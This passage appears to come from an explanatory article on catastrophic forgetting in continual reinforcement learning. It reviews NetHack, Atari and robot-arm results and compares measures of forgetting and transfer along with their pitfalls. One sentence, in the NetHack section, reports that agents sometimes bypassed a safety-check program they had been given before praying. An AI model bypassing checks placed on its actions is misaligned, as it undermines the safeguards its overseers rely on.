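Wołczyk and colleagues found the same pattern in three much larger environments. One was NetHack, a dungeon game with new levels in every run. Their network, pretrained to imitate a rule-based bot, scored about 5,000 points and rarely got beyond the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made the network worse. Adding a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy raised the score above 10,000, a record for neural networks at the time.

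In one experiment, an agent was pretrained on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from Room 7 onwards and then fine-tuned on the whole game. Its success rate in Room 7 fell while it was learning the earlier rooms. The success rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 again, but did not return to its original level.

A simulated robot arm had to complete four jobs in a row and already knew the last two from pretraining. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate on one of those two was zero. Overall, the fine-tuned agent did about as well as one trained from scratch. An agent that also rehearsed the pretrained behaviour completed all four jobs 80% of the time.

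The best evidence that missing data caused some of the forgetting comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle found deeper in the NetHack dungeon. Two of the remedies kept the agent close to its earlier behaviour, but in different situations. The agent struggled to keep the Sokoban skill when the remedy used situations it was currently meeting, which at first included no Sokoban. It retained the skill when the remedy used the expert bot's recorded games, which did include Sokoban, although the first remedy still produced the higher overall score. Sokoban also gives no immediate reward, which makes ordinary fine-tuning more likely to erode the skill.

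The NetHack record no longer stands. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), agents that learned to choose among longer-lasting behaviours kept improving over 30 billion training samples. Several researchers from the 2024 study then turned to language models. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues gave 14 models a library of ready-made skills such as exploring and fighting. This nearly tripled the models' average progress through the game, but only to about 2%.

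*Agent Plasticity* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 25,822 in one game. A single score isn't directly comparable with the earlier average. After a badly timed prayer caused an early death, the agent had gained a rule to pray only through a program that checked whether praying was safe. Later agents still sometimes bypassed the check and died.

### Do similar tasks interfere more or less?

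The PPO parking agent forgot how to park in one kind of bay while learning to park in a very similar one, so similarity between tasks doesn't always prevent forgetting. Part of the difficulty is that "similar" can refer to the situations two tasks present or to the actions they call for.

Bengio and colleagues write the interference between two examples as a product of three factors. The middle factor measures how much the network's outputs for the two examples depend on the same weights, and the outer two give the direction in which each example pushes its output. If the examples share no weights, the product is zero and neither affects the other. If they share many, the effect is large, and the directions determine whether learning one example helps or harms the other. The apple problem with a small c is a bad case because the two phases look almost the same to the agent but require opposite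 moves.

*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) kept the inputs the same across two tasks and varied only the second task's targets, from identical to the first task's to their exact opposite. There was no forgetting when the targets were identical, and forgetting was greatest when they were opposite.

When tasks can also differ in which weights they use, moderately similar tasks may cause the most forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lee, Goldt and Saxe that found this pattern. Evron and colleagues reached a similar result for linear regression in 2022, provided the model trained on each task only once. When it cycled through the tasks repeatedly, highly similar tasks caused the most forgetting. Later work by Evron and colleagues suggests that the peak at intermediate similarity depends on having many spare parameters,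 and that without them forgetting increases as the tasks become more different.

All of that concerns supervised learning. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 master's thesis posted online in 2026, Graham looked for the same relationship in reinforcement learning. The agent had to cross a network of connected points in as few steps as possible. It trained for 2,500 episodes on one network and 2,500 on an altered version, and was then tested on the first again. Graham ran 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity, with ten degrees of alteration.

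The study found no statistically significant independent effect of similarity on forgetting. For the two simpler levels, average forgetting was higher when the networks were very similar or very different than when they were moderately similar. For the most complex level, it was roughly the same regardless of similarity. Results varied widely, with some differences reaching thousands of steps. Graham suggests that similarity and complexity may act together.

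Several features of the study limit what we can conclude from this result about neural networks. The agent stored its values in a table with a separate entry for each state and action, so one entry could not change another through shared weights. It could forget only by overwriting entries that both networks used. There were also few very similar or very different pairs, so their averages are unreliable. Graham measured forgetting as the absolute difference in steps, so an agent that improved from 900 steps to 300 would count as having forgotten 600.

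The test itself may have added noise. The agent chose its moves partly at random, favouring those with higher values, but with a discount factor of 0.9, the values far from the goal are small and close together. Under the thesis's settings, an agent 20 steps from the goal with perfectly learned values would be only about 1.3 times as likely to step forward as back. Two tests of the same agent could therefore give very different step counts even if it learned nothing between them.

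## Which measures reveal forgetting and transfer?

Graham's formula counted any change on the old task as forgetting, even an improvement. Most other researchers calculate forgetting from the score matrix, where R[i,j] is the score on task j just after training on task i. They still disagree about which scores to subtract and how to average the results, and those choices can double the forgetting reported for the same run.

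### Filling in the score matrix

Most later work, like the three-task example, follows a procedure from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). They trained image classifiers, but the same steps work for agents. After training on each task, the model is tested on every task, including those it has not met yet, and the scores fill one row of the matrix. Testing before any training adds a row for the untrained scores b. The three-task example therefore has four rows of three scores, from twelve tests.

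For an agent, each test is a batch of episodes with learning switched off. The test episodes also have to stay out of the replay buffer, because training on them would give the agent practice at its old tasks.

The scores also have to be comparable. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, use a simulated robot arm and count an attempt as a success if the object ends up close enough to its goal. The training rewards differ from task to task, but a success rate means the same thing everywhere. Video games have no such common scale, so *ARROW* (2026) rescales each game's score:

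normalised score = (score − untrained score) / (single-task score − untrained score)

The single-task score comes from an agent that trains on that game alone. If an untrained agent scores 200 and a single-task agent 1,200, a fall from 1,000 to 700 becomes a fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

An agent's score also depends on whether the tester tells it which task it is facing. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that learns the ten digits in five pairs. If the tester says which pair an image comes from, the classifier only has to choose between two digits. Otherwise it has to choose among all ten, which is much harder. *Continual World* gives the network separate outputs for each task, so the tester has to say which ones to use. An agent that had to recognise the task for itself might score lower even with the same skills.

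Testing more often adds rows to the matrix, and each column then becomes a learning curve for one task. Frequent testing can take a lot of computation. In *CORA*, the agent goes through six Procgen games five times, and each test consists of ten episodes of every game. At the benchmark's usual testing interval, this means 600 tests and 36,000 test episodes per run.

### Final average and backward transfer

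With T tasks, the final average is the mean of the last row:

final average = (1/T) · Σ_j R[T,j]

For the three-task agent this is 0.70. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato pair it with backward transfer, which compares each task's final score with its score just after the agent trained on it:

backward transfer = (1/(T−1)) · Σ_{j<T} (R[T,j] − R[j,j])

Performance on task A fell from 0.80 to 0.45, a change of −0.35, and performance on task B fell from 0.90 to 0.70, a change of −0.20. The mean change is −0.275, which excludes task C because no task followed it.

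The two measures are linked:

final average = mean of R[j,j] + ((T−1)/T) · backward transfer

In the example, the scores just after training average 0.883, and forgetting takes away 0.183.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato advise preferring the model with higher backward and forward transfer when two models have similar final averages. This isn't always good advice for backward transfer, because if the final averages are equal, the model with better backward transfer must have learned its tasks less well initially.

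Their results include such a case, on 20 tasks of recognising rotated digits. A network with elastic weight consolidation finished with an average accuracy of 0.55 and a backward transfer of −0.19. A set of small separate networks, one for each task, finished at 0.56 with no forgetting. These figures imply that the first network averaged about 0.73 just after learning each task, compared with 0.56 for the separate networks. Someone who needs each skill mainly just after it is learned might well prefer the first network.

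Backward transfer can also be zero because gains cancel losses. If A had ended at 1.00 instead of 0.45, its gain of 0.20 would have exactly offset B's loss. Pan and colleagues avoid this by counting every gain as zero:

forgetting on task j = max(R[j,j] − R[T,j], 0)

This would average 0.10 over A and B. In the original example, where both tasks got worse, the average is 0.275, the same as backward transfer with the sign reversed.

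### Measuring from the best past score

Chaudhry and colleagues measure the fall from the best score in any earlier row:

forgetting = (1/(T−1)) · Σ_{j<T} (max_{i<T} R[i,j] − R[T,j])

For the three-task agent, the newer measure gives 0.45 for A and 0.20 for B, a mean of 0.325. This is larger than the mean loss of 0.275 under backward transfer because performance on A rose by 0.10 during training on B, then fell by 0.45. Backward transfer gives the net loss of 0.35 for A, while the newer measure gives the full drop of 0.45.

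Chaudhry and colleagues make the same point with a task whose accuracy goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and finally 0.5. Forgetting by their measure is 0.3, while backward transfer is -0.2 whatever the two middle scores are. The two measures can even have opposite meanings for the same task. If a score goes from 0.70 to 0.90 and then to 0.80, backward transfer shows a gain of 0.10 while forgetting shows a loss of 0.10.

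Both are reasonable for different purposes. Someone who relied on A when it worked 90% of the time now gets half that success rate. But to judge whether training on B and C helped or hurt A overall, the fair comparison is with 0.80, the level before that training began. One lucky test can also inflate the best past score.

Unrecovered loss uses the same idea but averages over all three tasks. It also includes the current score when finding the best score, so it can never be negative. Chaudhry and colleagues exclude the current score, so their measure turns negative if an old task finishes at a new high.

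*Continual World* measures from the score just after training, as backward transfer does, but reverses the sign and divides by the full number of tasks:

forgetting = (1/T) · Σ_j (R[j,j] − R[T,j])

The last task always contributes zero forgetting, so including it lowers the average. For the three-task agent, the average is 0.183 with the last task and 0.275 without it. The reduction is only 5% with 20 tasks, but 50% with two. *ARROW* and *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning* (2022) also include the last task in their averages.

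Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, a widely used set of robot-manipulation tasks, average over every later test instead of using only the last:

loss on task j = (1/(T−j)) · Σ_{i>j} (R[j,j] − R[i,j])

After training on task A ended, the agent's score on it was first 0.10 higher and then 0.35 lower, so the average loss on A is 0.125. The average loss on B is 0.20. The mean of the two is 0.16, half the figure obtained by measuring from the best past score. Averaging suits a robot that has to keep using its old skills throughout, because a loss that starts early and persists adds more to the average than an equal loss that appears only at the end.

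### Forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure forward transfer just before the agent starts training on a task, and compare it with the score of an untrained model:

forward transfer = (1/(T−1)) · Σ_{j>1} (R[j−1,j] − b_j)

The agent scored 0.20 on B before training on B, and 0.25 on C before training on C. It had scored 0.05 on both at the start, so the gains are 0.15 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.175.

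A large pretrained model may be able to do many tasks before continual training starts. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) train such models to control robots, so they subtract the pretrained model's score instead of an untrained model's. They warn that the result depends heavily on task order. For example, if C had come second, its score at that point would have been 0.10 instead of 0.25. They also report the final model's success on a separate set of tasks that never appear in training.

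*Continual World* instead measures how efficiently the agent learns the new task, by comparing two learning curves, one from the agent in the sequence and one from an agent that trains on the task alone. The area under each curve, divided by the length of training, is the average success rate during training:

forward transfer on task j = (area_j − area_alone_j) / (1 − area_alone_j)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. A result of 1 would mean the agent succeeded every time from the first step, and a negative result means earlier training slowed its learning.

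The three-task agent's average success during training was 0.60 on B and 0.70 on C. Suppose an agent trained on either task alone would have averaged 0.50. Forward transfer is then 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 for B and 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 for C. Pan and colleagues average the scores from the second task onwards, which gives 0.3. Wołczyk and colleagues also include the first task, which should score about zero because the agent has no earlier tasks to transfer from, so their average would be 0.2.

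The measure becomes very sensitive when the task is easy. A drop in average success from 0.50 to 0.45 gives −0.1, but a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 gives −1. If the agent that trains alone is perfect throughout, the formula divides by zero. *Continual World* leaves out such trivial tasks.

Wołczyk and colleagues also trained agents on pairs of tasks to judge how much transfer counts as a good result. For each task in their 20-task sequence, they took the best transfer from any single earlier task, and these values averaged 0.46. They expect an agent that remembers everything useful to do at least this well, and possibly better if it can combine what it learned from several tasks.

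A third version compares final scores. *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning* subtracts the score of an agent trained only on task j from R[j,j]. If the agent trained on the sequence reaches the same final score in half the time, this measure is zero, although the area measure would show a clear benefit.

Chaudhry and colleagues also compare final scores, but they subtract the learner's score from that of a reference model trained on all the tasks so far together. They call the result intransigence, meaning a failure to learn the new task. Without a comparison like this, an agent that never learns anything would look excellent, because it has nothing to forget.

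The area measure and both final-score measures require extra training runs. *CORA* avoids these measures because separate single-task runs would roughly double the computation, and uses only scores from the main run, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato do.

### Finding the task that did the damage

A's backward transfer of −0.35 does not show when the loss happened. *CORA* has a measure called isolated forgetting, which compares the score on an old task just before and just after training on a particular later one:

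isolated forgetting on j during i = (R[i−1,j] − R[i,j]) / M_j

Here R[i−1,j] is the score just before training on task i, and M_j is the absolute value of the highest score on task j during the run. For the three-task agent:

| Old task | During training on B | During training on C |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.11 | 0.50 |
| B | – | 0.22 |

The negative figure is a gain. Without the division by M_j, the steps for A are −0.10 and 0.45, which add up to its net loss of 0.35. Isolated forgetting therefore splits backward transfer into each later task's contribution.

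The first preprint of *CORA*, from 2021, instead measured forgetting from the best past score. Suppose the agent then trains on a fourth task, D, and its score on A stays at 0.45 throughout. The preprint's formula would still attribute a loss of 0.50 to D, because A is below its best score. Isolated forgetting would attribute no loss to D. The published version switched to isolated forgetting for this reason, and also stopped averaging over repeated cycles. For one baseline agent with no protection against forgetting, the Atari forgetting score is 5.6 in the preprint and 2.3 in the published version.

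Results from Du, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning*, show why it helps to separate tasks, although their robots learned by imitation and not from rewards. They calculated the same before-and-after difference, without dividing by the highest score, for 80 pairings of an old task with a new one. In the worst five pairings, success on the old task fell by an average of 20%. In the other 75, it rose by 0.1%. The average loss over all 80 is about 1%, which would look like a slight decline across most pairings instead of a severe loss in a few.

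Isolated forgetting measures what the agent lost while training on a task, but that task may not be the only cause. Earlier training on task B may have left the weights where a small further change would greatly harm performance on task A. Changing the task order is one way to check. Du and colleagues tried three orders and found that one skill, putting cream cheese in a bowl, got worse each time the robot learned to put the bowl on a plate. That makes it much more likely that the two tasks themselves conflict.

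### When tasks come round again

If the agent cycles through A, B and C repeatedly, A comes before C in the first round and after it in the second. "Forward" and "backward" then stop being clear. *Don't Forget the Critic* uses one formula for every pair of tasks:

Final Transfer to j from i = (R[i,j] − R[i−1,j]) / M_j

Final Transfer is isolated forgetting with the sign reversed, so a negative number means a loss. It also applies to tasks the agent has yet to learn and to the task it is currently training on. In the example, training on C has a Final Transfer of −0.50 to A, −0.22 to B and +0.74 to C itself.

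Final Transfer misses a drop in performance that recovers before the phase ends. Suppose that in a later round, the score on A starts at 0.90, falls to 0.30 halfway through training on B, and is back at 0.90 by the end. Final Transfer is zero, but a robot at work could have spent a long time mostly failing at an old job.

Worst Transfer uses the lowest score during the phase instead of the last one:

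Worst Transfer to j from i = (lowest R on j during i − R[i−1,j]) / M_j

Worst Transfer here is (0.30 − 0.90)/0.90 = −0.67. The experimenter has to test often enough to find the dip. With a single test at the end of each phase, the lowest score is also the last, so the two measures are identical. But when tests are frequent, a single unlucky one can produce a bad Worst Transfer.

*Don't Forget the Critic* also averages Final Transfer over all the test tasks for each training task. As printed, the formula includes the task the agent is training on, where it would normally improve. For training on C, the values −0.50, −0.22 and +0.74 average to almost zero, even though the agent lost half its skill at A. The separate values for each pair of training and test tasks are much more informative.

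### Signs, names and swapped indices

In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition, negative backward transfer means that the agent forgot. But several robotics papers report "negative backward transfer" (NBT) as a number that is positive when the agent forgets and negative when old tasks improve. Hu and colleagues report an NBT of −2.4 for one method, which means that success on the earlier tasks rose by 2.4 percentage points on average. In *ARROW*, a positive value under the heading "Forgetting (Backward transfer)" also means forgetting.

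The same abbreviation can also stand for different calculations, even on the same benchmark. Three groups report both NBT and forward transfer, or FWT, on the *LIBERO* tasks. Liu and colleagues, who created the benchmark, calculate FWT as the average success rate at 11 points during training on the task. Du and colleagues use the score just after that training. Neither calculation compares the agent with one that lacks the earlier experience, so a high value may only mean that the agent learns well. Hu and colleagues measure the gain before training on the task begins.

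This is how the three-task agent would score under each definition, using the untrained score as Hu and colleagues' starting point:

| Definition | NBT | FWT |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, *LIBERO* | 0.16 | about 0.60 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| Du and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.88 |

The 0.60 is approximate because it uses the agent's success rate over all its training episodes instead of the 11 tests. The two NBT figures of 0.16 leave out the last task, for which the formula is undefined.

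*CORA* and *Don't Forget the Critic* also multiply their results by ten to make tables easier to read, so a loss of half the highest score appears as 5.0 or −5.0.

Another source of mistakes is the order of the matrix's two indices, which varies between papers. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato put the task the agent has just trained on first and the test task second. *CORA*, *Don't Forget the Critic* and Du and colleagues reverse this order. Chaudhry and colleagues define their scores with the training task first, but write their four-task example with the test task first.

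Swapping the matrix's rows and columns can badly distort the results. For the three-task agent, it would change the final average from 0.70 to 0.43 and backward transfer from −0.275 to −0.675, because the calculation would treat scores on tasks the agent had not yet learned as scores on tasks it had forgotten. These scores are usually low and easy to spot, and they lie above the diagonal if each row is a stage of training.

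### The measures side by side

In this table, i is the task the agent trains on, j is the task it is tested on, and T is the last task. M_j is the absolute value of the highest score on j during the run.

| Measure | Formula | Question answered | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final average | mean of R[T,j] over all tasks | How well does the agent do all its tasks at the end? | Whether a low score comes from forgetting or poor learning |
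| Backward transfer | mean of R[T,j] − R[j,j] over j < T | Did later training help or harm old tasks overall? | Rises and falls in between; gains that cancel losses |
| Forgetting from the best score | mean of max_{i<T} R[i,j] − R[T,j] over j < T | How far have old skills fallen from their peak? | Which task did the damage |
| NBT as in *LIBERO* | mean of R[j,j] − R[i,j] over i > j, then over j < T | How much worse were old skills, on average, during later training? | How much of the loss remains at the end |
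| Forward transfer before training | mean of R[j−1,j] − b_j over j > 1 | How much of a new task can the agent already do? | How fast it then learns |
| Forward transfer by area | (area_j − area_alone_j) / (1 − area_alone_j) | Does earlier experience improve performance during training? | Whether the agent later forgets the task |
| Forward transfer by final score | R[j,j] − score of an agent trained on j alone | Does earlier experience lead to a better final result? | How fast the agent got there |
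| Isolated forgetting | (R[i−1,j] − R[i,j]) / M_j | How much of an old skill did the agent lose during one later task? | Dips that heal before the task ends |
| Final Transfer | (R[i,j] − R[i−1,j]) / M_j | What was the net change on any task during one phase of training? | Dips that heal before the phase ends |
| Worst Transfer | (lowest R on j during i − R[i−1,j]) / M_j | How far did a skill fall at its lowest point? | Whether it recovered; dips between tests |

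## When do the forgetting measures themselves mislead?

A researcher can calculate every measure in that table correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, most easily by crediting an agent with keeping a skill it never learned.

### An agent that never learned has nothing to lose

Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained several agents on three small grid-world puzzles in turn. One of them, Impala, is a powerful deep reinforcement-learning method with no special provision for continual learning. Its average forgetting was 0.00, which would look perfect on its own, but its average performance was also 0.00, and a score at the bottom of the scale cannot fall (a floor effect). With ten times as much training, its performance rose to 0.16 and its forgetting to 0.06.

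A partial floor effect is harder to spot. The three-task agent's backward transfer was −0.275. A weaker agent whose score fell from 0.15 to 0.05 on A and from 0.90 to 0.45 on B would have the same backward transfer, even though it lost half its score on B, the only one of the two tasks it had properly learned.

Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, deal with this by first deciding which tasks count as learned. Their threshold for each task is 90% of the average best success rate of agents that train on it from scratch. Coverage is the share of tasks on which the agent reaches the threshold just after training. The loss is then an average over those tasks only:

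normalised backward transfer = mean of (R[T,j] − R[j,j]) / R[j,j] over learned tasks

Threshold retention is the share of all tasks on which the agent still meets the threshold at the end.

If agents that train alone reach 0.80 on every task, the threshold is 0.72. The three-task agent learned both A and B, and its normalised backward transfer over the two is −0.33. The weaker agent learned only B, and its figure is −0.50.

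Lillo and Cheney compared ten methods on five grid-world tasks, each presented twice, with 20 training runs per method. The results for four of them show why the extra columns matter. L2Init penalises changes in the weights from their initial values, and Deep Fourier Features changes the network's activation function so that it can keep learning.

| Method | Backward transfer | Coverage | Normalised backward transfer | Threshold retention |
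|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −0.262 | 0.37 | −0.695 | 0.14 |
| L2Init | −0.134 | 0.11 | −0.469 | 0.02 |
| Deep Fourier Features | −0.101 | 0.09 | −0.212 | 0.01 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −0.014 | 0.41 | −0.021 | 0.05 |

Measured by plain backward transfer, L2Init forgot about half as much as ordinary fine-tuning. But it reached the threshold on only 11% of the tasks, and its score on those tasks later fell by nearly half.

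Elastic weight consolidation does well even on the normalised measure, with a loss of 2%, but the share of tasks on which it met the threshold fell from 41% just after training to 5% at the end. This can happen if many scores started just above the threshold and slipped just below it. Relative gains on some tasks can also cancel losses on others. On a hard task with a low threshold, a rise from 0.20 to 0.40 counts as +100%, enough to offset the complete loss of another skill. The normalised figure should therefore be reported with coverage and retention.

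This repair has two further problems. Each method's normalised loss covers a different set of tasks, so a method that learned only the easiest task is judged on that task alone. The threshold is also strict. Even the agents trained from scratch met it on only 33% of tasks immediately after training, partly because it is based on their best scores rather than their last ones.

### Counting gains as zero

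Pan and colleagues' formula for forgetting counts any improvement on an old task as zero. Suppose later training raises performance on task A from 0.50 to 0.90 but lowers performance on task B from 0.90 to 0.70. The formula gives 0 for A and 0.20 for B, an average of 0.10. The average would be the same if A had stayed at 0.50, so it leaves out the large improvement on A.

Clipping also makes noise look like forgetting. If an agent's true success rate stays at 80%, its scores on 20-episode tests before and after some later training will still differ by chance. Over many tasks, these differences average out to zero, but clipping counts every gain as zero, which leaves an average apparent loss of about 0.05. Measuring from the best past score has a similar bias. The best of ten such tests averages about 0.93, so the unchanged agent would appear to have lost about 0.13 on average.

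The fix is to report average gains and average losses separately, along with the net change. In the example with A and B, the average gain is 0.20, the average loss is 0.10, and the net change is +0.10. Wołczyk and colleagues keep the sign in their robot-arm benchmark, so improvement on an old task would appear as negative forgetting. Their report that they saw none is therefore informative.

### Two results from one set of tests

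The final average and the forgetting measure both depend on the scores at the end of the run, so a high average and low forgetting are not independent signs of success. If luck in the last round of tests adds 0.05 to each of the three-task agent's scores on A and B, the final average rises from 0.70 to 0.733, and forgetting by Wołczyk and colleagues' formula drops from 0.183 to 0.15.

The redundancy also affects comparisons between methods. If two agents score the same just after training, the one with the higher final average must have the lower forgetting, so reporting forgetting as well as the final average adds no evidence. Reporting the average just after training alongside the final average is more useful. Readers can then subtract to get the forgetting and see whether a method did better because it learned more or because it lost less.

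### Dividing by the wrong range

Dividing a loss by the task's range of rewards can mislead when the range comes from the agent's own results. An agent that climbs from 100 to 1,000 and later loses 300 has a normalised loss of 300/900, or 0.33. An agent that climbs from 100 to 120 and falls back to 100 has a normalised loss of 1.00, although it lost only 20 points, which it may have gained by chance. If early crashes had given the first agent a starting score of −5,000, its 300-point loss would be a normalised loss of only 0.05.

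*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* normalises forgetting by dividing it by the difference between an agent's initial and final results. It compares seven methods on robot-arm tasks, measuring results by success rate. The three methods with the least normalised forgetting had success rates of 1%, 12% and 14%. The other four had success rates between 79% and 89%.

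The most extreme case was CPPO-PID, a version of PPO with a safety constraint. It succeeded 1% of the time, and its normalised forgetting was −0.618, which looks like a large improvement between visits. Because success was so rare, the range used to normalise forgetting was probably tiny, so a change of a percentage point or less could have produced that score. Plain PPO succeeded 89% of the time and had a normalised forgetting of 0.440.

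It is safer to divide by a range that is the same for every method, such as the gap between untrained and single-task scores that *ARROW* uses. Reporting the raw scores as well lets readers check whether that range is too small to give a meaningful result.

### Noise that looks like transfer

That comparison used averages over 20 episodes and five training runs per method. If an agent's true success rate is 80%, the difference between two 20-episode tests has a standard deviation of 0.13, so chance alone can produce an apparent gain or loss of up to about 0.25. Reducing that to 0.05 would take about 490 episodes per test.

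Training runs differ because they start from different random weights and involve different random events, and more test episodes cannot remove these differences. Kessler and colleagues tested DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. Its average forgetting over 20 runs was −0.11, which suggests that later training slightly helped the old tasks. But the standard deviation was 0.30, so a 95% interval for the average runs from about −0.25 to 0.03 and includes zero. With only five equally variable runs, the interval would extend about 0.37 on either side of the average. The average also hid a loss that appeared in the learning curves for the separate puzzles, where DreamerV2 partly forgot how to open a door with a key.

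Wołczyk and colleagues recommend many training runs and typically use 20. They calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the completed runs to see how much the average varies. One run of their 20-task sequence takes about 100 hours on an eight-core machine, so 20 runs of one method take about 2,000 machine-hours. This computing time probably explains why many studies use fewer runs.

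Even a narrow confidence interval may not account for the order of the tasks. Lillo and Cheney repeated their experiment with the tasks in reverse and then in a scrambled order. Backward transfer for elastic weight consolidation was −0.014 in the original order, −0.169 in reverse and −0.287 in the scrambled order. The 95% interval around each figure was only about ±0.05 or ±0.06, because it covered repeated runs in a single order. A researcher who had tried just the first order might have concluded that the method led to little forgetting.

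### Tuning with hindsight

Before training starts, a designer has to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Researchers usually try many combinations over the agent's whole life and report the best. That isn't possible when deploying an agent in a changing world, because most of the changes have not happened yet.

Suppose a fast setting gives 90% success during the first 1% of the agent's life but averages 30% over its whole life. A slower setting gives 60% at first and averages 80%. A designer who tunes over the whole life would pick the slower setting and report 80%. A designer who could test only the first 1% would pick the fast setting and get 30% over the whole life.

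*K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024) proposes tuning an agent's settings on only the first k percent of its life, then fixing them and running the agent to the end. The paper tests this with a DQN agent that moves a paddle to catch falling balls. Every 10,000 steps, two entries in the agent's observation swapped places. The run lasted 10 million steps, so tuning on the first 1% covered about ten swaps out of a thousand. The agent tuned this way learned quickly, but its performance collapsed after the tuning period. Tuning on the first 1% had given a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning over the whole life gave 0.0001.

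The published version, *Position* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2025), reports that all the algorithms do equally well when researchers tune them over an agent's whole lifetime, but that recent algorithms designed for continual learning outperform the standard ones when tuning covers only a fraction of it. Lifetime tuning can therefore hide the difference an experimenter wants to find.

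The collapse was in current performance, so it doesn't prove that the agent lost old skills. But the same hindsight can make a forgetting score look better than it should. A method that penalises changes to old weights needs a penalty strength, and the best strength depends on how much the later tasks conflict with the earlier ones. Wołczyk and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest final average, which they could only know after running the whole sequence. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* came closer to a realistic procedure. It tuned its continual-learning methods on the first task and the first new one, although the simulated running robots went through eight phases.

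Choosing k, the percentage of the run used for tuning, takes judgement. In another environment, where the rewards for some items switched every 150,000 steps, Mesbahi and colleagues used 20% of the run so that tuning would include each version of the rewards once.

### Does a lost score mean lost knowledge?

Suppose two agents both fall from 0.90 to 0.10 on task A. When A returns, one is back at 0.80 after 20 episodes and the other takes 100, as long as a novice. Their scores were identical, but the first agent had kept something useful. The psychologists' idea of savings turns this into a measure:

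savings = 1 − (time to relearn / time a novice needs)

The first agent's savings are 80% and the second's are zero.

Lillo and Cheney measured how many steps their agents needed to reach the threshold when a task returned. Agents that started from scratch took 7.75 million steps on average, and agents trained with ordinary fine-tuning took 6.55 million, or 15% fewer. The intervals extended more than two million steps either way, so the difference may not be real. Agents trained with L2Init took 9.54 million steps, more than those that started from scratch.

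The paper's own method, TeLAPA, took only 3.35 million steps, 57% fewer. It stores a large archive of different policies for each task. When a task arrives, it tries out some of them and continues training from a promising one. Yet TeLAPA's backward transfer was −0.303, the worst of the ten methods, probably because the final test used the current policy, while much of what the system had kept was in the archive. Backward transfer is the relevant measure when the old skill is needed immediately, and relearning time when there is time to retrain.

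An agent can relearn a task quickly without having remembered it. Suppose a novice needs 100 episodes to learn A and an agent returning to A needs 30, a savings of 70%. If an agent that trained on B and C but never on A needs only 40, general experience accounts for 60 of the 70 episodes saved. This third agent is an important control because comparing only with novices can make forward transfer look like memory.

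Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because the agent may have lost plasticity or the training procedure may be failing to use what the agent has learned. Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on the same task twice in a row, with no other task in between to cause forgetting. On some tasks the first round of training gave surprisingly little benefit in the second, and they traced most of the problem to emptying the replay buffer before the second round.

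### Forgetting as inconsistent predictions

Sanati and colleagues wanted a definition of forgetting that does not depend on scores. They point out that a learner can lose relevant knowledge without any immediate change in performance, or perform well while holding wrong beliefs. Their definition starts from the learner's predictive distribution, q, which gives the probability of every possible future sequence of observations and outputs.

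Imagine copying the learner and letting the copy generate the next k outcomes from its own predictions. The copy then trains on those outcomes as if they were real, and ends up with new predictions. Averaging the new predictions over everything the copy might have generated gives a second distribution, q*_k. The learner is k-step self-consistent if and only if

q(H^{t+k:∞} | Z_{t−1}, H_{0:t−1}) = q*_k(H^{t+k:∞} | Z_{t−1}, H_{0:t−1})

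Here Z_{t−1} is the learner's state, including its weights and any buffer, H_{0:t−1} is its history so far, and H^{t+k:∞} is the future from step t+k onwards. If the two sides differ, the learner forgets. The size of the difference is its propensity to forget:

Γ_k(t) = D(q ‖ q*_k)

where D is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, such as KL divergence. The reasoning is that a learner's own predictions contain nothing new to it, so training on them should, on average, leave it unchanged.

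For example, suppose a learner predicting coin flips starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. After three heads and a tail, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. Updating on an imagined head would raise this to 5/7, and updating on an imagined tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighted by the learner's own predictions, the average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as before. Sanati and colleagues prove that every exact Bayesian learner has a propensity of zero, even if its model of the world is wrong.

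Because of that last condition, the measure can miss a loss of performance. Suppose the learner sees 90 heads in 100 flips, and then someone secretly swaps the coin for one that gives 10 heads in 100. The learner's model assumes a single coin, so its probability of heads drops from 0.89 to 0.50. If the first coin comes back, a retest would show that the learner predicts it much worse than before, even though its propensity to forget is zero throughout. Sanati and colleagues would call this a justified change of belief rather than forgetting. That is a reasonable definition, but it would not help an engineer whose robot can no longer do its old job.

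A second test uses a learner that clearly discards old data. It predicts heads with probability p, and after each flip it moves p a tenth of the way towards 1 for heads or 0 for tails. After 50 more flips, a flip has about half a percent of its original influence. Starting from p = 0.80, an imagined flip moves p to 0.82 or 0.72, and the average, weighted by the learner's own probabilities, is still 0.80. The inconsistency appears only in predictions about more than one flip. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.64 before the imagined flip and averages 0.6416 after it. The full definition therefore detects this learner's forgetting, but comparing only the average prediction for the next flip would not.

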